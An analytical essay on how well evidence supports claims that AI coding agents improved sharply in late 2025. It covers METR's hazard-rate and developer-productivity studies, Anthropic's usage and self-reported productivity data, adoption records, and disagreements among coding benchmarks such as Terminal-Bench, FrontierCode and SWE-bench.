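METR's tests offer some evidence on whether agents got better at recovering from mistakes. In 2025, Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* found that the results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of task length. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length, perhaps because they corrected earlier errors.

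In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a re-analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve:

probability of success = exp(−(L/λ)ᵏ)

L is the length of the task in human time, λ sets how long a task the agent can manage, and k sets how the risk changes during the task. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower k means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

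A falling risk weakens the threshold effect. If a new model doubles an agent's 50 percent horizon, success on a task twice as long as the old horizon rises from 25 to 50 percent when risk is constant. With a k of 0.6, it rises from 35 to 50 percent, which is a smaller gain but still a large one.

Hamilton's estimates also cast doubt on whether Opus 4.5 was better at recovering. Across generations of models, k barely changed, and nearly all the progress came from λ. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to be an exception because the gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons was wider than a k of 0.6 would produce, and closer to the human pattern. But its fitted k was typical of AI agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects that the data on any one model are too noisy. A low k also doesn't prove that a model recovers, because a test that mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length would show a falling risk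 even if the risk on each task were constant.

Studies that examine agents' runs suggest that recovery is less common. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. But the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repaired a mistake and went on to succeed. Most of the tasks were also research questions, not programming. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also finds that agents seldom recover from their first mistake, and argues that catching it matters more than making fewer errors. It treats the recovery result as only directional because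 the sample is small.

Success can fall faster than independent errors predict. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a test of ten models, the open model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks but 22.2 percent of tasks about four times as long, where the formula gives 33 percent. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. That can't fully explain the gap, because the formula already treats a single mistake as fatal, so the longer tasks must also have been harder at each step. The average over all ten models fell less steeply, from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, so the formula doesn't always overestimate success. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, calls independent errors a useful null model, not a confirmed law, and finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

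Users also fix errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of those with users it rated as experts ended in verified success, compared with 4 percent of those with novices. Two people can therefore get quite different reliability from the same model.

Fable's persistence adds another mechanism, because the model can retry a job that failed. If each attempt succeeds 37 percent of the time, three independent attempts give a 75 percent chance of at least one success. At 13 percent per attempt, the chance is about 35 percent. Retrying only helps if the agent can check the result, for example by running a test suite or seeing that a glitch has disappeared. It also doesn't help with jobs that the model gets wrong every time, which METR found to be common for GPT-5 on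 tasks near its time horizon.

### Why people date the change differently

The 20 minutes for briefing and checking was an assumption, and the real figure varies more between workplaces than the models differ from each other. For a small script whose output is easy to test, it might be 5 minutes. Delegating a 100-step job then saves time once the agent succeeds more than about 8 percent of the time, which the 98 percent agent already does. In an old payment system with few tests, briefing and checking might take 40 minutes, and even the 99.5 percent agent would lose time, averaging 64 minutes for an hour's work. The team with the payment system would therefore see no turning point with the same three models that gave the other team an early one.

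One developer's team reached its turning point with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, a year before the change that Karpathy described. It was the first model that could handle the team's boilerplate, the repetitive code that every project needs. Later models impressed the team less because better boilerplate added little, and the team trusted none of them with core business logic, where a subtle error could corrupt data for years. The developer expects the same pattern with large one-off jobs. A team facing a difficult software upgrade will try each new model on it until one succeeds, and will then have only easier upgrades for judging the next model.

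The changes in the other accounts are also spread over time. Steinberger's first was in August 2025. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes two, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January, and estimates that AI's share of the coding work rose from 20 percent in August to about 60 percent. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* suggests that Karpathy's reversal may apply more to new or personal projects than to existing ones. Many of the most striking reports concern personal projects, where mistakes do little harm. Ashworth's project was a lighting program for an audience of three, which he would never have had time to write by hand.

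If limits vary this much, the threshold account doesn't easily explain the winter of 2025–26. It predicts turning points spread over a year or more, but a great many people reported theirs within about ten weeks. Several strong models arrived within weeks of each other after a slow autumn, which would have taken many teams past their limits at about the same time. The reports would also cluster if something led many people to look at the models at the same time.

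### Other explanations for that winter

The holidays are the simplest such cause. Willison and Fowler, who both think the models improved, say that people too busy to experiment during the year spent the Christmas break trying the new releases. When orange_puff asked what explained the surge in an *Ask HN* thread on Hacker News, one developer, who had used AI coding tools since 2024 and had seen "no sudden huge jump", blamed a holiday marketing campaign on Twitter that spread a fear of missing out. Another answered that growth had been predictable and had become good enough for people to notice, which is the threshold account.

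Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models better and had better tooling around them. Harness changes and Opus's release-day price cut could also have made the models seem to improve suddenly.

These explanations make different predictions. If the holidays only gave people time to play with agents, use should fall back when work resumes. If people were copying each other, agents should spread through teams without much effect on output. If a better harness was the cause, it should help older models as well. If the threshold account is right, success on a fixed set of jobs should rise moderately while the share of work people delegate rises sharply, at different times for different kinds of work.

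GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, provides a record that doesn't depend on memory. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects. Adoption slowed from September to December 2025 and turned up sharply at the start of 2026. The researchers consider this consistent with the stronger models released late in the year. It fits equally well with Willison's account, in which people experimented in December and used the tools for real work from January. The data count each project's first use of an agent, so they can't show whether people later stopped. Growth also differed between tools. The curve for Claude has all the turning points, while the curve for GitHub's own Copilot is steadier. More free time alone would be expected to lift both.

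Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, is a better test of imitation. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. Imitation was strong. Engineers' odds of trying Copilot CLI were 216 percent higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager used it. But adopters of either agent also merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, a pull request being a batch of code changes that a team reviews and accepts. The gain lasted through the four months. This is evidence against both a holiday fad and pure imitation, though a merged pull request isn't the same as useful work, and engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt. The study doesn't show whether October's models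 would have done as well, because it began after the new ones arrived.

Anthropic's usage records come closest to showing a threshold effect. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth across model releases, so the models' ability can't be the only cause. The increase would be smooth if many users passed their own thresholds on different days, but also if people gradually came to trust the tool. There was a similar shift in debugging, which fell from 33 to 19 percent of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, though new users with other kinds of work could have caused some of the drop.

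The decisive comparison would be to run the same jobs on the October and December models in the same harness, which none of these studies did. When Opus 4.5 came out, Willison asked the companies for something close to this, a prompt that failed on Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded on Opus 4.5. He admitted that he had let his own collection of such tasks lapse. In the testimony, the nearest thing to such a test is Steinberger's VibeTunnel conversion, but he made his two attempts months apart. By the second, Codex could also compact its history, and it did so several times during the five-hour run.

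## How far developers' impressions can be trusted

Without such a test, the case for a sudden change in late 2025 depends heavily on developers' impressions. Earlier that year, METR found that experienced developers could be wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years, and collected data from February to June 2025. Each developer listed tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that they would have done anyway. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers could choose any AI tool, and most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, according to Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

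In METR's trial, developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

The developers recorded their own times, and those reports were accurate enough to reveal the slowdown. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which depends on how long the same job would have taken without it, and they never saw that. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison that the trial doesn't fully explain the gap. Rush's colleague Kwa has since attributed part of it to inexperience with the tools.

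The trial involved few people, tools from early 2025, and code the developers already knew very well, so it can't show that developers were wrong about Opus 4.5. But it means that a strong feeling of being faster is poor evidence of how much faster someone is, or even that they are faster at all.

### Why METR couldn't repeat it

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, of whom 10 had taken part in the original. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results the following February:

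| Developers | Data collected | Time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. The interval for the returning developers overlaps slightly with the original one, although the central estimates are 37 points apart. People soon posted that METR had found an 18 percent productivity boost, but Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

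Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for METR's study. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. Across all ten, AI saves 20 percent of the time. If the developer submits the six and only one of the four, the measured saving will be about 7 percent. As AI becomes more useful, developers leave out more of the tasks it speeds up, so the estimate could stay low while the real benefit grows.

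METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Given all this, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It also thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases that judgement on conversations with the participants, and its original trial had shown that kind of impression to be unreliable.

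METR considered several replacements, including shorter and better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same task. In November 2026 it tried a version of the same-task design in which nobody has to give up AI, which avoids the refusal problem. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with further training.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

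This test gives two models the same job, a kind of comparison missing from the dispute about December 2025. It favours Willison's view that Fable 5 was a large improvement over earlier models. But it was a pilot with a single task that has a measurable goal, the kind of work on which models have improved fastest. Without the same test on earlier pairs of models, we can't tell whether 1.8 times in four months is unusual.

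### Asking people how much AI helps

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. METR suspected that such answers overstate the benefit, so it also asked questions about how much more valuable their work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

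The gap comes partly from jobs that people would never have done by hand. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would otherwise take 120 hours. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours (120 for the website and 36 for everything else), so this person appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website matters little, the week's work is worth hardly more than before.

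METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how long the same work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI could replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The first and third questions should have matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. People apparently don't have a stable estimate for a survey to collect.

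Other results suggest that the reported gains are too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

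Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's original trial, which was running in March 2025, found that AI slowed down a different group of developers. If people overstate the gain by the same proportion every year, the rise from 1.3 to 2 could still be roughly right. But nobody has shown that the overstatement is constant, and figures a year apart can't show whether the improvement came steadily or all at once in the winter.

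#### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff have reported the largest productivity gains. METR's November assessment drew on interviews and informal polls in the company's Slack. According to The Indian Express, staff using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI.

| Date | Model | Productivity reported by staff |
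|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | About 12 times |

These figures don't form a proper series, because fewer than 20 people, all heavy users, answered the Opus 4.5 survey, while 130 took part in a Slack poll for Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.5 figures had already met with disbelief in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, mainly because of the METR trial. Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated from outside the companies that AI had made research engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

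METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the staff survey cited there gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends more precise questions, ideally asked by a third party, and says Anthropic could reasonably leave the survey out of its system cards if the company doesn't think the answers reveal much.

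METR gave the October figure little weight because, as Infobae reports, staff had put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

A rough calculation shows how far the 12-fold figure is from the measured progress. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research depends on the speed of the researchers and on computing power:

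speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute kept growing as before, researchers working 12 times as fast would make research almost 4 times as fast. METR measured an acceleration of 1.9 times on Anthropic's index. Even if AI caused all of that acceleration, the formula implies that researchers became about 3.2 times as fast, roughly a quarter of the speedup they reported. The comparison is inexact because the 1.9 covers a whole year, while the 12 concerns only the newest model, whose effect on later models won't have shown up yet. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also says that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

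### What eight times more code implies

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic. If a researcher spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and their code output has since grown by a factor M, then in the simplest economic model their total output has grown by:

U = M^β

If half of the time is spent coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job.

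The obvious objection is that the answer should depend on how useful the extra code is. If researchers need ideas and experiments more than code, eight times as much code shouldn't help them much. Kwa found that this hardly matters, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly:

| How well extra code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed | Time now spent coding | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
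| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the top row, researchers would cut back on coding because they need other things more. They could still produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for the rest of their job. In the bottom row, they would spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would be enough. Kwa also tried assuming that AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, which lowered the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

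The weak point in this estimate is the eightfold increase in lines of code. In METR's original trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduced the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which lowered the estimated gain to about twofold. Staff may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the eightfold figure, calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

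Kwa still thinks an estimate of about 2.5 times is reasonable. Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but objects to concluding so much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With that increase, Kwa's formula would give a gain of about 1.6 times, the same as the outside estimate from the spring.

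The quarterly figures are more relevant to the dispute about timing. Code per person was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The largest proportional rise came just after the December that Karpathy named. But Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, and links the next quarter's rise to Mythos Preview, which nobody outside the company had yet used. Programmers elsewhere may have changed their habits around the same time as Anthropic's staff, but with weaker models.

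### Faster coding, slower review

Developers who correctly judge that they write code faster can still misjudge how much more their team produces. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies. Because the companies adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare changes at companies that had just adopted a tool with changes at companies that hadn't.

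After companies adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). That is close to the 24 percent rise in merged pull requests among adopters at Microsoft. But there was no statistically significant change in how fast the companies finished whole features. The average time between submitting a pull request and merging it grew by 49 percent, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled.

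A developer who writes code with an agent saves time, but some of the work shifts to the colleague who reviews it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes a similar pattern in data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual gains lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when many companies were still working out how to use agents, so their average may understate what a well-organised team can get from using agents. The average also combines adoptions from different dates, so it can't show whether agents suddenly improved that winter.

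### Claude Code sessions

Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran from October 2025 to April 2026, the months in dispute. It used a model to judge from each session's transcript whether the user had achieved their goal, rather than asking users how productive they felt. A session counted as a verified success only if it also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or code that the user committed to the project.

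Success rates rose over the seven months, both for people in software jobs and for everyone else. The main text doesn't give monthly rates, so it doesn't show whether they climbed steadily or jumped after Opus 4.5. The estimated value of the average session, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work, also rose, by 27 percent. It is therefore unlikely that people succeeded more often just because they had switched to easier work.

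Even a monthly series would be hard to interpret. The mix of work changed a great deal, with writing and data analysis doubling from about 10 to 20 percent of sessions. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Its evidence of success includes users saying in the session that they got what they wanted, so the measure still partly depends on their impressions.

How developers define success affects their impressions as much as the trend does. Among sessions in which people in software jobs changed code, 34 percent were verified successes and 89 percent were at least partial successes. One developer could conclude from these sessions that agents usually fall short, and another that they nearly always help.

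Transcripts also provide no comparison with the same work done without AI. METR's *Notes* list Amy Deng's attempt to estimate productivity from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts of METR's technical staff, and Deng aimed only to set an upper limit on the gain.

### What developers can judge

Developers are most reliable when they report events they saw and don't have to estimate anything. Steinberger could tell that models had failed to convert part of VibeTunnel and that GPT-5.2 succeeded, because he could see whether the program ran. Users can also notice when something stops working, as they did in the spring of 2026, when their complaints about coding agents proved correct.

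Developers also seem to have some idea of where AI helps. In METR's second trial, they predicted how long each task would take with and without AI before they knew whether they could use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks that developers expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent on all tasks. The difference is small, and the sample has the gaps that METR described.

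Developers' choices can be more informative than their estimates. Some developers turned down $50 an hour for work on their own projects because they would have had to do half of it without AI. This is fairly good evidence that they value the tools, though people can also value a tool for making work more pleasant. Hypothetical offers are weaker evidence because nobody has to follow through on them. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month, and researchers at OpenAI said they would trade 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months.

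Developers are bad at estimating how much AI helps, because they would have to know how the work would have gone without it. They also struggle to tell what caused an improvement. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes the rise from 1.4 to 1.6 times to better models, better tools, people learning to use them, and a shift towards work that suits AI. Developers experience all of these together and have little reason to test them separately.

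Developers' recollections of when models improved are partly reliable. A developer can usually remember roughly when an agent first finished a job it used to fail, but the model may have been able to do it for some time before anyone tried. For someone who tried agents only occasionally, as Ashworth did, the date shows only that the models had become good enough by then.

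## Why coding benchmarks disagree about the same models

A new model can score far above its predecessor on one benchmark and about the same on another. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra replaced the two-month-old GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's strongest model. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.9 percent and Sol 37.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line jobs for agents. In the same announcement, they scored 61.2 and 60.9 on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

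OpenAI ran Terminal-Bench itself, and Artificial Analysis produced the index scores. Artificial Analysis has since run Terminal-Bench too and revised its index. The table compares these results with those from two other coding benchmarks, FrontierCode and DeepSWE, and from OpenAI's internal test of moving databases between systems.

| Measure | Source of scores | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
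|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI | 57.9 | 37.3 | +20.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 59.1 | 39.9 | +19.2 |
| Database migration | OpenAI | 63.9 | 42.7 | +21.2 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | OpenAI | 53.3 | 47.5 | +5.8 |
| DeepSWE | OpenAI | 74.1 | 72.7 | +1.4 |
| DeepSWE | Artificial Analysis | 68 | 72 | −4 |
| Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 61.2 | 60.9 | +0.3 |
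| Intelligence Index 4.3 | Artificial Analysis | 53 | 47 | +6 |

Artificial Analysis also found that Astra leads on Terminal-Bench. It ran all 66 tasks three times and measured a gap equal to about 13 tasks, close to OpenAI's figure. The DeepSWE results, however, don't establish which model is better. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any reasoning effort, while Artificial Analysis ran both at the maximum, and more effort doesn't always raise a score.

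DeepSWE also barely separates strong models. All six in OpenAI's table score between 67.4 and 74.1 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.3 points behind Astra on DeepSWE, but its 19.1 percent on Terminal-Bench is a third of Astra's score.

### How the index changed in a week

Artificial Analysis first judged that Astra offered "similar performance" to Sol, in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. It then changed the tests in its index. On 4 September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6 and 96 percent, and added two tests of professional work. Days later it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0 and added a test of business software. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Astra 6 points ahead of Sol.

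Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10 percent of the revised index, so Astra's lead there supplies about 1.9 of those 6 points. Another 2 probably come from a measure, weighted at 5 percent, of how often a model makes up answers on a knowledge test (51 percent for Astra, 92 percent for Sol). Much of the gain on the index therefore has nothing to do with coding.

The revisions also erased one model's lead over another, though neither model had changed. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on version 4.1.1 and by 57 to 55 on version 4.2, and the two tied at 53 on version 4.3.

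Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index shows why scores from different versions of an index shouldn't be compared. GPT-5.6 Sol led the index with 80 points in July, according to Artificial Analysis's *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). OpenAI's September table lists Sol at 65.1, and by 9 September its score was 55. OpenAI's newer model, Astra, scored 62 that day, which was higher than Sol's score on the same date but would look far worse next to Sol's 80 from July.

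Terminal-Bench accounts for nearly all of Astra's 7-point lead on that index. Artificial Analysis attributes the lead to Terminal-Bench (56 against 37 percent) and a test of answering questions about code (62 against 54), partly offset by a lower score on DeepSWE. Without Terminal-Bench, Astra's average would be only 2 points ahead. Whether Astra was a step change therefore depends largely on whether Terminal-Bench resembles the work someone wants done.

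### FrontierCode and the gap between rivals

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether an agent's code is good enough for a project to accept. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain. A solution earns points on a list of weighted criteria, but it gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compared eight models on a new version and on version 1.1:

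| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points behind Opus 5.5 on 1.1 | Points behind on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 7.0 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 19.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 7.6 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 10.4 | 27.8 |
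| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 26.2 |

On version 1.1, five rivals are within 8 points of Opus 5.5. On version 2.0, only GPT-6 Astra is.

#### What Cognition changed

The new tasks come from 55 percent more code repositories and include security patches and performance work. The reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1. Tasks also have 43 percent more blocking criteria on average.

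A longer list of blocking criteria would lower every score, but it wouldn't by itself widen the gaps between models. Suppose a task goes from ten blocking criteria to fourteen, and an agent meets each one independently. An agent that meets each criterion 95 percent of the time would fall from a 60 percent pass rate to 49 percent, and one that meets each 90 percent of the time would fall from 35 to 23, so they would lose 11 and 12 points. In Cognition's results, Opus 5.5 lost 9 points and Gemini 4 Argon lost 21, so the new tasks or criteria must also be harder for the weaker models in particular.

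Cognition emphasises a group of criteria it calls thoroughness. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests something different. One of its tasks asks for a faster version of a network-analysis library, and the prompt specifies which features to omit, how the hidden test will check correctness, and that the result must run at least 5,000 times as fast. An agent that is excellent at meeting a hard specification can still be poor at working out what a vague one requires.

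Older coding benchmarks mostly check whether the code works. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, may still reject working code because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or comes with useless tests. That may help explain why agents did worse in METR's tests when people graded their work. If a new model is mainly better at passing automated tests, its scores can rise faster than the share of its code that a team would keep.

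Instructions can also affect such scores. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 with a message telling it to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. The message resembles part of Codex's standing instructions, and OpenAI says it didn't tune the wording for the test. But OpenAI mentions the message only for Astra's scores, so it may account for some of Astra's 5.8-point lead over Sol.

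#### One lead on two scales

The wider gaps on version 2.0 don't necessarily mean that the models differ more than they seemed to. In Epoch AI's formula, the gap between two models' log-odds of success equals the difference in their capability times the benchmark's slope. If both versions of FrontierCode measure the same ability, a steeper version should multiply every log-odds gap by the same factor.

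Most models' gaps to Opus 5.5, measured in log-odds, grew by a similar factor between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. For Grok, Gemini, Muse, DeepSeek and Kimi, the gap is between 2.6 and 3.2 times as large on version 2.0. GPT-6 Astra's gap doubled, but it was so small on version 1.1 that the ratio means little. The one clear exception is SWE-2, whose gap grew more than fivefold as it fell from third place to sixth. These ratios are rough, because FrontierCode gives partial credit and the log-odds formula is meant for the share of tasks solved.

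Most of the change therefore seems to come from version 2.0 spreading the same models further apart. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on version 1.1 and by 19 points on version 2.0, but both leads largely reflect the same difference in ability. On Epoch AI's index that month, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, tied with Fable 5.1 and close behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

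Cognition sells a product built around models that need help, so it has a commercial interest in a benchmark on which agentic software engineering "remains far from solved". Its benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, now also affects other rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine parts of version 5 of the Intelligence Index, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka puts its weight at 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for Terminal-Bench.

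FrontierCode 2.0 shows neither a step nor a slope so far, because Cognition's comparison contains only current models.

### SWE-bench and its successors

Scores on FrontierCode 1.1 began to bunch together when the best models were still at about 55 percent. A more familiar problem arises when the best models score close to 100 percent. A model that halves its failures goes from 60 to 80 percent on a hard test, but only from 96 to 98 percent on an easy one, where the gain is easy to mistake for a tie.

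The highest score a model can legitimately reach is often below 100 percent too. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Frontier models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified were approaching the test's ceiling by early 2026. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes developers moving to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI. All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python, while the public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

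Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro made room for large differences between models again. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Fable 5 looks like a leap on that test, but it led GPT-5.5 by only 3.8 points on Epoch AI's index. LeoDex is a weak source, but if its figure is right, scores on SWE-Bench Pro had reached the level seen on SWE-bench Verified in late 2025, when Opus 4.5 solved 77 percent. The coding table in OpenAI's September announcement includes neither version of SWE-bench.

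#### The harness can reverse the ranking

Companies usually test their models in their own harness. CAIS instead ran every model in Terminus-2, a plain harness that gives the agent a command line and no special tools. The two approaches rank the same models differently:

| Model | CAIS, in Terminus-2 | Figure the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
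| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 57.7 |

GPT-5.4 scores 4.3 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the companies' figures but 6.2 points lower in CAIS's runs. Opus 4.6 has more than double the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in METR's measurements, and it scores either 1.8 or 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.5, depending on whose figures are used.

CAIS found that OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex than in Terminus-2, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and about 25 for GPT-5. Comparing these two models in Terminus-2, a plain harness, would therefore show about 21 points more progress than comparing them in Codex. Much of the apparent improvement in Terminus-2 would be the newer model coping better with poor tools, which matters little to a programmer who already uses Codex.

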